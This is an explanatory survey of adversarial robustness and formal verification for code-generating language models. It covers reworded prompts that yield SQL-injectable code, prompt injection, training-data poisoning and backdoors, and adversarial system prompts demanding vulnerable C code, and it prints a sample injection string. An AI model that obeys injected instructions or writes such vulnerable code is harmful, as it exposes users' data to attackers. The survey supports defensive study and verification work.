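# Adversarial robustness and verification for neural models that generate executable code

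## How models that write programs differ from classifiers

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep producing acceptable outputs when someone alters its input, usually to make it fail. Verification is the attempt to prove, rather than just test, that a network or program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Research on both developed around networks that output a label or a number. A code model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, that outputs program text or commands. Developers use code models to complete lines in an editor, to write whole functions from English descriptions and, as coding agents, to edit multiple files and run commands over many steps. Because someone will run the output, a wrong output means something different for a code model than for a classifier.

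### Labels and numbers

An image classifier f maps an image x to a label. An adversarial example is a slightly changed image to which the classifier gives a different label. In the usual notation, which Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, set out before extending it, this is a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size that still counts as small. The limit on size stands for the idea that the change should not matter, because a person looking at both images sees the same thing. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists, among the well-known cases, stop signs that vision systems took for speed limit signs.

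A regressor outputs a number, such as a steering angle, and here the definition needs one more ingredient. A small change to an image should leave its label exactly as it was, but some movement in a numerical output is normal, as *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) points out. Somebody has to state how much movement is too much. Machiraju and Balasubramanian call that amount θ and count a changed input φ(x) as adversarial when

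‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖ ≥ θ

Their network N predicted steering angles from road images, and φ added fog to those images. A human driver would steer the same way with or without the fog, but the network's predicted angle changed by nearly one radian on average, or about 60 degrees.

Source code raises a further difficulty because an attacker cannot add faint noise to a variable name. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) therefore replaced the limit on the size of a change with a requirement that the altered program do exactly what the original did. Such a change is called a semantics-preserving transformation. They tested code2vec, a network that suggests names for pieces of code, on a sorting routine, and it predicted "sort" with 98.54% probability. After they renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", it predicted "contains" with 99.97% probability. Although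 the input was a program, the output was still a label, and anyone could see that it was wrong.

### Writing one token at a time

A code model has no list of finished programs to choose from. It works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the request and everything written so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token; the surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. For a request x and a program y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

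p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

One request therefore yields a probability distribution over programs. This distribution can be wide even when the network gives one token a high probability at every step. For example, if each token in a 200-token program had a probability of 0.99, the network would generate that exact program only about 13% of the time.

A setting called temperature affects how much of this spread a user sees. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and it picks less likely tokens more often as the temperature rises. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, generated three programs per request at temperature zero and found differing test results in only 2 of 324 cases, which they attributed to rounding on the graphics processor. At a temperature of 0.8, they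 needed ten programs per request and a significance test to distinguish the effect of a changed request from random variation.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, represent the same process as a function G(u, r) of a prompt u and a random seed r. Each pair gives one output, so each prompt has a set of possible outputs. This separates whether a bad program can come out at all from how often one will. An adversarial example for a code model is therefore a small change to the request that should not matter but makes the model write a wrong program or become markedly more likely to write one.

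### A database lookup, worded two ways

Suppose a web application has to look up a subscriber by email address. A developer asks a code model to "find the given email in the subscriptions table", and the model writes this line:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

A colleague asks it to "use the given email and find it in the subscriptions table", and gets this one:

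```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The text in capitals is SQL, the standard language for database queries. The first program passes the email to the database library as a separate value, so it is treated as a value whatever characters it contains. The second joins the email into the text of the query. Both return the same row for an ordinary address, so both pass a functional test that uses only ordinary addresses. But the second is open to an attack called SQL injection. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the email box, the query selects every row where the email is empty or where 1 equals 1, and the visitor receives the whole table.

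The example is a simplified variant of one that Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They gave GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, an unfinished web application with a comment asking for a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions. Of the 25 programs it offered, 6 were open to SQL injection, and the top-ranked one was safe. When they reordered the clauses of the comment, 10 of 25 were vulnerable, including the top-ranked one. With samples this small, the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be due to chance. But the rewording would have given a developer who accepts the first suggestion a vulnerable program instead of a safe one.

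Sternfeld and colleagues provide newer and more systematic evidence. In one case, they asked DeepSeek-Coder for code to unpack an archive into a folder. Changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the request led the model to omit the check that keeps files inside that folder. They tested open-weight models, mostly with 30 to 70 billion parameters, so these models are somewhat less capable than the strongest in use.

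The two lookups also show why the definition for classifiers does not suit models that write programs. Thousands of programs could perform each lookup correctly, using different variable names, libraries or orders of steps, so a change in output does not by itself indicate failure. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) compares the programs' behaviour instead. If the model writes program P for the original request and P′ for the reworded one, it fails when some test input d gives P(d) ≠ P′(d). Because this test compares the new program with the original rather than with the specification, a rewording that leads the model to repair a faulty program also counts as a failure. Sternfeld and colleagues avoid this by counting improvements and deteriorations separately.

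Rewordings are also harder to measure than changes to pixels. Paul and colleagues define two distances around a request. The distance to failure, Δ, is the distance to the nearest rewording on which the model fails. The safe distance, ∇, is the distance to the farthest rewording for which the model succeeds on it and on every nearer one. For images the two are equal. Sentences are discrete, so in general only ∇ ≤ Δ holds, and both numbers are needed. Both also depend on what counts as a rewording. The method replaces words with their neighbours in a table of word meanings, and it changed a request to replace "a specified character with another character" into one to replace "a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues included such slips deliberately, because people make them too, but failure on that sentence is weak evidence that a model is fragile.

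A single token can decide what the whole program does. The two lookups are identical up to the equals sign, where one continues with a placeholder and the other with a quotation mark. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the natural continuation after the quotation mark is to join the email into the query. The model may partly decide even earlier. Sternfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of the request, whether the program it was about to write would be both functional and secure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.78 for SQL injection. They averaged 0.67 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak encryption method. One plausible explanation is that the model settles a function's structure before it starts writing but chooses individual values as it writes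 them, though nobody has yet tested this directly.

A classifier has made its error once it outputs a wrong label, but the unsafe lookup does harm only when it runs on a real table with input from an attacker. Testers therefore have to judge what the program would do on inputs they have not tried. Besides returning a result, a running program can delete files, change settings or send data elsewhere, so Amer and colleagues judge generated programs by the actions they perform as well as the values they return.

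Finally, a program can be correct without being secure, like the unsafe lookup, which does what the developer asked. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the functionally correct programs from four open-weight models failed a security test. A program can also be secure without being correct, as a function that does nothing is. The same paper describes a program, written with the help of retrieved security advice, that checked a web request's language setting for injection characters but then accepted only one language. The sensible measure is therefore the functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks for which the program passes both kinds of test. However, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on AI for code and found that most code generation benchmarks score programs only on functional tests.

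### Rice's theorem and the need for an oracle

A simple tool can tell the two lookups apart, but no tool can do the same for every program. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has the property or none does. A behavioural property depends on what the program does, not on how its text looks. Whether a program will ever delete a row it should have kept is a question about behaviour, whereas a text search can check whether it contains the word DELETE.

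Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the reason with a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens a safe if it finds one. Opening the safe stands for any forbidden act, so the program is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A checker that judged all such programs correctly could also determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can do. In one version, the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying it as harmless would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

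Running a program for long enough will reveal a forbidden action if the program ever takes one, but no amount of running can identify every program that never does. Secrecy means that a program's public output stays the same whatever the secret is, and Pérez-Acle proves that no method can always confirm either a leak or the absence of one. A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but for some programs the checker must then run for essentially the whole limit.

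Amer and colleagues prove that if a language model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only when an algorithm can decide what is forbidden. Otherwise, a filter that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof puts no lower limit on the average error, since it concerns the number of wrongly blocked outputs and not their rate. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were adversarial constructions, not typical programs. Rice's theorem should therefore be a greater concern when checking code that an opponent may have designed to evade the check than when checking an ordinary lookup.

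In practice, everybody replaces the undecidable question with a decidable one, and the procedure that answers it is called the oracle. A test suite runs the program on finitely many inputs, which can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. A static analyser looks for faults without running the code. It may be sound, meaning that it reports that a property holds only when it does, but it then rejects some good programs. A proof checker accepts only programs that come with a proof, which works because checking a proof is mechanical even where finding one is not. Symbolic verification, which proves a property of a network for a whole set of inputs at once, also needs a decidable substitute when the property concerns what a generated program does.

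Any figure for the robustness of a code model therefore depends on both the model and the oracle. Paul and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so they use test inputs generated from both programs instead. If those inputs were all ordinary email addresses, the two lookups would count as equivalent under their oracle. A security test that sends the hostile input would distinguish them, as would CodeQL, the static analyser Pearce and colleagues used to assess their results. The same limit applies when a model's input is code. Yefet and colleagues limited their changes to renaming variables and adding unused code because both are safe without any analysis of what the program does.

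### Who changes the input

NIST sorts attacks on generative models by what the attacker controls. For code models, the most important attackers are those who write the prompt, control material that the model reads, or control part of its training data. An attacker may also control the model's parameters, for instance by altering a model that other people then download.

An attacker who prompts the model can send requests and read the code it returns. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) assumes that this attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters or training data, but understands code and common programming errors, and tries variations of a prompt until one produces a faulty program. The motive is often unclear, since the person who asks for a program is usually the one who will depend on it. Such attacks are dangerous mainly where a service runs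 the generated code on other people's data, as when a chatbot turns customers' questions into database queries. In other settings, experiments that vary the prompt mostly simulate accidents such as typing errors and odd phrasing. Paul and colleagues call resistance to these accidents operational robustness, to distinguish it from adversarial robustness.

While it works, the model may read a web page, a library's documentation or a project file that someone else controls. Instructions hidden there can take over the model's behaviour, an attack known as prompt injection. Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, which NIST likens to the flaw behind SQL injection. In the unsafe lookup, the database similarly cannot distinguish the developer's query from the visitor's email. An attacker can also influence the model without writing an instruction. Pearce and colleagues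 found far stronger evidence of this than their rewordings gave. When they added one vulnerable database function to the file around their request, 17 of 18 generated programs were vulnerable, compared with none of 18 when they added a safe function.

An attacker who controls training data acts before the model exists. Developers of large models collect text from across the internet, so an attacker may only need to publish code where they will find it. NIST notes that attackers may also be able to buy web domains that a published dataset points to and replace the content there. Poisoning makes the model misbehave in ordinary contexts, while a backdoor makes it misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, say that a realistic attacker can supply less than 5% of the training data, and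 they criticise earlier experiments that assumed more. A model with a backdoor can return the unsafe lookup even when the developer's request is flawless, and testing reworded requests will not expose the fault unless one of them contains the trigger.

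## Proofs about the network: symbolic verification and abstraction

However many reworded requests a model passes, another one might still make it fail. Symbolic verification tries to settle the matter for all of them at once by reasoning about the arithmetic inside the network. Researchers developed it mainly for classifiers, where the usual question is whether the label stays the same for every input in a given region. A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. If f_A is the score of the label it gives to the original input x, the property to prove is

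f_A(x′) > f_B(x′) for every other label B and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A proof of this property is a certificate, and the largest ε for which the certificate holds is the certified radius.

### Exact search

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are on and which are off, a simple network is linear, so a solver can quickly check whether any matching input breaks the property. Exact methods search through these on-off patterns until they find a counterexample or run out of patterns. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

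Guy Katz and colleagues made this search practical for small networks in 2017 with Reluplex, a solver that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problem is NP-complete (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025, *Towards Robust LLMs*), so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

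### Intervals and tighter shapes

Abstraction avoids the search by replacing the exact set of values at each point in the network with a simpler set that contains them all. The simplest choice is an interval. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, which computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

and outputs one label if the score is positive and another if it is not. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.6, 1.0] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0, 0.4]. Neither is ever negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. The lowest possible score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the highest is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Every number in [0.2, 1.0] is positive, so one pass of simple arithmetic has proved that the label is the same for infinitely many inputs.

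But the bound is loose. The ReLUs change nothing here, so the score equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and its true range is [0.4, 0.8]. The interval calculation paired h₁ = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no single input satisfies both. The loose bound didn't affect the result because only the sign of the score mattered. Abstraction is sound, but it can raise false alarms. If the label had required a score above 0.3, the intervals would have failed to prove that the score meets this requirement, even though it does.

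One remedy is linear bound propagation, which uses tighter shapes by storing each bound as a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. In the example, x₁ then cancels and the bounds are exact. The method loses precision only where a ReLU's input can have either sign, because it must then enclose the bend between two straight lines. Another remedy is to split the input region. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 gives a score interval of [0.3, 0.9] for each half, and finer splits bring the lower bound arbitrarily close to 0.4. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools now combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

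### What the tools can prove

VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven in the ranking. The organisers ran the tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with at most six hours for each benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150. The winner was α,β-CROWN, whose results on some of the benchmarks show how far the methods reach:

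| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| cGAN | Image generator plus a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| ViT | Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
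| VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved substantially since Reluplex, and three of them decided every ACAS Xu problem with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. Network size alone does not determine how hard a problem is. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

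The ViT benchmark is the most relevant to code models because large language models are also transformers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately kept its networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and replaced one operation with another. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. However, the team also removed the problems that an older method could easily prove, so the 75 undecided cases overstate the failure rate on typical images.

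Most of the code models that Sternfeld and colleagues tested had 30 to 70 billion parameters, roughly 200 to 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and at least 390,000 times as many as the larger ViT network. When the competition uses sentences, a separate language model first turns each one into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the 4,000-parameter classifier that takes those numbers as input. These results may already be out of date, since VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026.

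Verifiers can have bugs too. One benchmark has 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is probably wrong. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but the tools that came second and fourth overall reported proofs for 12 and 18 problems.

### Edits to text

Even a much faster verifier would not carry over directly to code models. One reason is that requests are discrete, and listing every edited version works only when few edits are allowed. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) calculated that allowing just four deletions and one substitution in a 300-character text gives about 20 billion variants.

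Their method, A3T, covers some of these edits by abstraction. A network reads each character or word as a vector, its embedding, so a whole text is a point x in a space of many dimensions. The user specifies a type of edit and a budget δ, the number of times the edit may occur. A3T lists the texts x₁ to x_m that are one edit away and moves each of these points δ times as far from the original:

vᵢ = x + δ(xᵢ − x)

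A3T then takes the convex hull of x and the points vᵢ, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Suppose the text is "ab", a typing error can turn "a" into "z" or "b" into "g", and the budget is two. The texts one edit away are "zb" and "ag". Doubling their distances from "ab" gives the points vᵢ, which form a triangle with "ab". The text with both errors, "zg", lies at the midpoint of the triangle's longest side, so A3T covers it without listing it.

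Nearly all the points in the triangle lie between characters and so match no text, and two of its corners lie beyond "z" and "g", where there may be no character. Passing the hull through a network takes a lot of computation, so A3T then encloses it in a box of intervals. If each character were a single number, the box would have twice the area of the triangle and four times the area of the smallest box around the four real texts. The network has to give the right answer throughout the box. When Zhang and colleagues trained a character-level classifier of film reviews with abstraction alone, its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 58.8%, from 77.0% with ordinary training, and guessing would give about 50%. A3T therefore uses abstraction only for some edits and searches for bad cases among the rest, which kept accuracy above 70%. This makes the classifier more robust, but the search does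 not amount to a proof.

Code makes this harder in two ways. A3T can abstract only edits that preserve the length of the text, but replacing one variable name with another often changes the number of tokens. A renaming must also change every occurrence of the variable at once. Replacing the hull with a box removes the link between occurrences, so the box includes programs in which only one occurrence has the new name. Those programs may not run, and a verifier could reject a model because of inputs that a semantics-preserving renaming would never produce.

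### Attention

Attention in transformers is also hard to bound. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it reads. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. When the input varies, the query and the keys both vary, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

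For a query number q and a key number k that both lie between 0 and 1, the product qk is at most q and also at most k, so both are valid linear upper bounds. When q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18 and q is the tighter bound, but k is tighter if the values are swapped. A verifier that uses only one of the bounds is sometimes very loose, and one that keeps both ends up with exponentially many combinations in later layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the bounds by writing the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), so that well-developed methods for bounding ReLUs apply. They tested this on 1,400 problems with ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a small language model, and got tighter bounds than the previous best method on most of the problems. These classifiers read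 a whole sentence and output one label.

A weak certificate alone doesn't distinguish a fragile model from a loose bound. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, measured the looseness for each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one test, each token vector that a head reads could move by 1% of its length. Plain intervals overestimated the worst case by about 19 times the most the head's output could really move, linear bounds by 2.2 times, and Ataei's own method by 0.1 times. Replacing a word probably moves its vector by far more than 1%, and all these bounds get looser as the movement grows.

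The cause is the same as in the interval example. A method that bounds one operation at a time adds up worst cases that no single input can produce together. Ataei's method considers the operations of a head jointly, but it took a median of 22 seconds for one head reading five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. The basic linear method took at most 0.02 seconds on five tokens. Ataei's method also covers only a single head. A code model passes each layer's output to the next, so later layers start from bounds that are already loose, and Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

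One of Ataei's theorems suggests that the continuous box causes part of the difficulty. Finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard over boxes, even with only two tokens. If each token is limited to a finite list of values, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. That would suit code well, since an attacker chooses from a list of possible names. But the result covers only one head and does not show how to keep the choices separate through dozens of layers.

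### A certificate for every token

A classifier runs once and needs one certificate, but a code model runs again for every token. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token. To prove that a 200-token program stays the same for every request in a region, a verifier must show at each of the 200 steps that the chosen token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The proof would establish that all these requests produce exactly the same text, which is a stronger property than necessary.

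If a certificate fails at some step, two or more tokens remain possible, and the verifier has to follow each of them. If two tokens remain possible at each of 20 steps, the verifier has to consider 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 programs. It needs new bounds for every branch because each has its own history. Some of these programs may be artefacts of the abstraction. For example, one request might allow a certain token at step 3 and another request might allow a certain token at step 9, while no request allows both.

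When a model samples at a temperature above zero, every token normally has some probability, so nearly every text is possible and a proof that no bad program can appear would usually fail. A verifier can still bound the probability of bad outputs, as *BEAVER* (2025) does. Even at temperature zero, rounding can decide a near tie between two tokens. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so a certificate should allow a margin for rounding on the hardware that will run the model.

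### From scores to behaviour

The competition's tools accept properties written as inequalities between numbers, such as "this label scores higher than that one". Some useful properties of a code model fit this form. For the database lookup, a verifier could try to prove that the placeholder always scores higher than the quotation mark at the point where the two versions diverge. A proof would rule out one route to SQL injection after one particular beginning, but the model could still join the email into the query on an earlier line or write a second, unsafe query further down.

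The important property is that no visitor's input can change the query's structure. This property concerns the code's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies, and no general formula can express it in terms of token scores. Any decidable substitute would also have to be expressed as arithmetic on the network's outputs.

The cGAN benchmark shows one way to get such a substitute. Its generator produces a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools verify the two as one large network, proving that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The proof covers the estimate, not the picture itself. Someone could similarly attach a neural network that scores programs for security, but any mistakes in its scores would carry over to the proof. The proof would also have to cover token selection, where the output jumps from one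 program to another instead of changing gradually as a picture does. Type checking during generation instead checks the program text directly, regardless of what the network computes.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

Another idea is to translate the transformer into a simpler machine that existing verification methods can handle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighted automata for this purpose. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and, for each token, arrows between them, each with a number. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the numbers along each path that spells it and adds the products. With suitable numbers, the weight of a text is its probability. Algorithms for comparing and combining automata have existed for decades, and a good translation would allow their use on language models.

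Agarwal and colleagues do the translation in two steps. They first argue that a recurrent network, which reads tokens one by one and updates a memory, can compute attention by keeping running totals. They then build a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. If a few underlying patterns account for the whole table, the automaton uses them as its states and reproduces the model exactly up to that length. Otherwise it approximates the model, with an error bound that depends on how much of the table the patterns don't account for.

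The size of the table is the obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token texts, so a table of two-token beginnings and endings has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, and the database lookup alone is longer than two tokens. The theory also covers only single-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real model. They add a statistical test of whether a model's outputs come from approximately the same distribution as a known automaton's, but the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with text length. For now the work is a theoretical link between two fields, and even a perfect translation into an automaton would not solve the problem of behaviour.

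### Settling for less than a full proof

These obstacles matter less if a weaker guarantee than a full proof is enough. Levy and colleagues argue that it often is, since safety standards in fields such as aviation limit the probability of failure rather than requiring that failure be impossible. Their method, RoMA, estimates the share of inputs in a region that change the label. It samples variations of the input, records the classifier's confidence in its second choice for each, and fits a normal distribution to those values to estimate how often the second choice would win. On small networks, its estimates differed by at most one percentage point from those of an exact counting method. For ACAS Xu networks on which the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, RoMA took less than 16 minutes. It needs no access to the model's parameters, so Levy and colleagues could also apply it to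 language models used as sentiment classifiers.

This is a convincing reply for accidental rewordings, because a developer cares about how often typing errors cause trouble. It is much weaker against an attacker, who can search for the one variation that works. If one rewording in a million triggers the unsafe lookup, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. RoMA's fitted curve is meant to account for such rare cases, but it may not reflect a backdoor. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, addresses the worst case within a region, with a stated confidence rather than certainty. RoMA would also need changes to assess generated programs. A program has no second-choice label whose confidence could serve as a warning, so an oracle, which also makes errors, would have to judge each sample.

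Partial proofs are the other fallback. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes solvers and abstraction as limited to small networks so far, but predicts that progress in abstraction will make individual properties provable for models with billions of parameters. This is plausible for narrow properties, such as which of two tokens ranks higher after a fixed prefix. It is less plausible for whole programs, because even perfect bounds would not reduce the number of branches or provide a formula for behaviour.

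A proof about a small component is already feasible. The safeNLP benchmark suggests using a verified classifier to filter what reaches a larger language model, and a coding service could screen requests this way. The certificate would cover every point inside the benchmark's boxes around known rewordings, but an attacker's wording could fall outside those boxes, where the certificate guarantees nothing.

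## Proven bounds on the probability of a bad program

For a classifier, the question was whether any input in a region can change the label. For a code model that samples its tokens, it is more useful to fix the prompt x and ask how much of the probability falls on acceptable programs:

P(x) = the sum of p(y | x) over every program y that the oracle accepts

If P(x) is 0.75, the model writes an unacceptable program for this prompt one time in four. Computing P(x) exactly would require listing every program the model could write. *BEAVER* presents a method that examines the most probable programs first and tracks the total probability of those it has not yet examined, which gives proven lower and upper bounds on P(x). The method uses the network's output probabilities but does not analyse the arithmetic that produces them, so it avoids the loose boxes and attention bounds that limit symbolic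 verification.

### Growing a tree of programs

The method stores partial programs in a tree. The root is the empty text, and each branch adds one token with its probability. The leaves form the frontier. Each leaf is a finished program that the oracle accepted, one that it rejected, or an unresolved text.

At every step, the method takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is unfinished, the method runs the network once and adds a branch for each possible next token. If the text is finished, the method applies the oracle. The bounds then follow from the frontier:

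lower bound = total probability of the accepted programs

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected programs

Suppose a model is writing the database lookup and has just written the equals sign, after which the safe and unsafe versions differ. It gives the placeholder a probability of 0.72, the quotation mark 0.22 and all other tokens together 0.06. To keep the example short, the rest of the line counts as a single token.

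| Step | Most probable unresolved text | Probability | Action | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line up to the equals sign | 1.00 | Run the network | [0, 1] |
| 2 | Line with the placeholder | 0.72 | Run the network | [0, 1] |
| 3 | Finished safe lookup | 0.70 | Oracle accepts | [0.70, 1] |
| 4 | Line with the quotation mark | 0.22 | Run the network | [0.70, 1] |
| 5 | Finished unsafe lookup | 0.20 | Oracle rejects | [0.70, 0.80] |

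The remaining 0.10 is unresolved, with 0.06 on other tokens after the equals sign and 0.02 on other endings after each of the two main choices. The method classifies a prompt as risky if P is below 0.9, safe if P is at least 0.9, and undecided if the bounds do not settle the matter. This prompt is certainly risky, because P would be only 0.80 even if all the unresolved probability turned out to be acceptable. The threshold is lenient, since a model may write an unacceptable program up to one time in ten for a prompt certified as safe.

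The bounds are sound because the probabilities of a text's branches add up to the probability of the text itself. The probabilities of the tips therefore always add up to 1, and every program the model can finish is either a tip or extends exactly one unresolved tip. Accepting a program can only raise the lower bound, and rejecting one can only lower the upper bound, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Real vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so the method keeps at most the 500 most probable at each step. It counts the probability of the others as possibly acceptable, which loosens the upper bound but keeps it valid.

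The user also chooses a tolerance ε, and the method stops when no unresolved text has a probability above ε. A text can never be more probable than its own beginning, so any method that resolves everything above ε must run the network on every unfinished text above ε. This method runs it only on those texts, so it covers the tree in the fewest runs possible. That doesn't prove it is the best method for reaching a verdict. The developers also tried a rule that favoured branches where they had already found violations. On one model, it used 30% more runs but left 122 of 300 prompts without a verdict, compared with 143 for the original method.

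### What sampling would find

If a model generates an unsafe program 20% of the time, five samples will all be safe with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third. Even when all five are safe, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe programs runs from 0 to 52%.

Few people would rely on five samples, though. In the insecure-code experiment below, the tree took about 1,140 runs of the network per prompt, enough to sample about 36 completions of 32 tokens each. For a failure rate near 20%, 36 samples give a 95% confidence interval about 28 percentage points wide. The tree's bounds were 25 points apart on average for the one model whose gap the developers report in detail. For the same amount of computation, the tree is therefore not much more precise than ordinary sampling. Its advantage is that its bounds are certain to hold if the probabilities are exact, while the sampling interval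 has only 95% confidence.

*BEAVER* reports a larger advantage because it compares the tree with a stricter kind of sampling, which adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct programs drawn. These bounds also hold with certainty, but drawing the same program again doesn't tighten them. Across five models and 300 insecure-code prompts, the tree certified 592 of the 1,500 cases as risky and 214 as safe, while strict sampling certified 485 as risky and 126 as safe. The tree also needed about a third fewer runs.

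### An experiment with insecure C code

For this experiment, the developers took 32 pieces of C and C++ code from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark for secure coding. Each piece stops just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure, such as a copy into memory with no length check. The models had to continue the code in at most 32 tokens. The developers combined each piece with each of 128 adversarial system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of the user's request, and randomly drew 300 of the resulting 4,096 prompts. They used a temperature of 1 and a tolerance of 0.001.

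| Model | Parameters | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky share of all 4,096 prompts, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103 | 54 | 143 | at least 29.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117 | 59 | 124 | at least 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120 | 19 | 161 | at least 34.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97 | 57 | 146 | at least 27.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155 | 25 | 120 | at least 45.9% |

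One prompt took a little over two minutes. The developers ran 32 prompts at a time and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. These models are far larger than the 76,000-parameter transformers on which the best symbolic verifier failed to decide many problems. A larger network makes each run slower, but the number of runs depends only on how the model spreads its probability.

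Each verdict on a prompt is proven, but the percentages in the last column extend the results from 300 prompts to all 4,096 with a statistical guarantee. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true shares may be higher. The 4,096 prompts all come from the same 32 pieces of code, so the percentages do not apply to C programming in general.

They do not carry over to ordinary requests either. The system prompt, which the developers print in full, instructs the model to produce deliberately vulnerable code for testing a security tool and not to refuse or mention security, so complying is arguably the correct behavior. The experiment therefore measures how readily models comply when pressed for insecure code, and it is only weak evidence of how often a developer with an innocent request receives such code.

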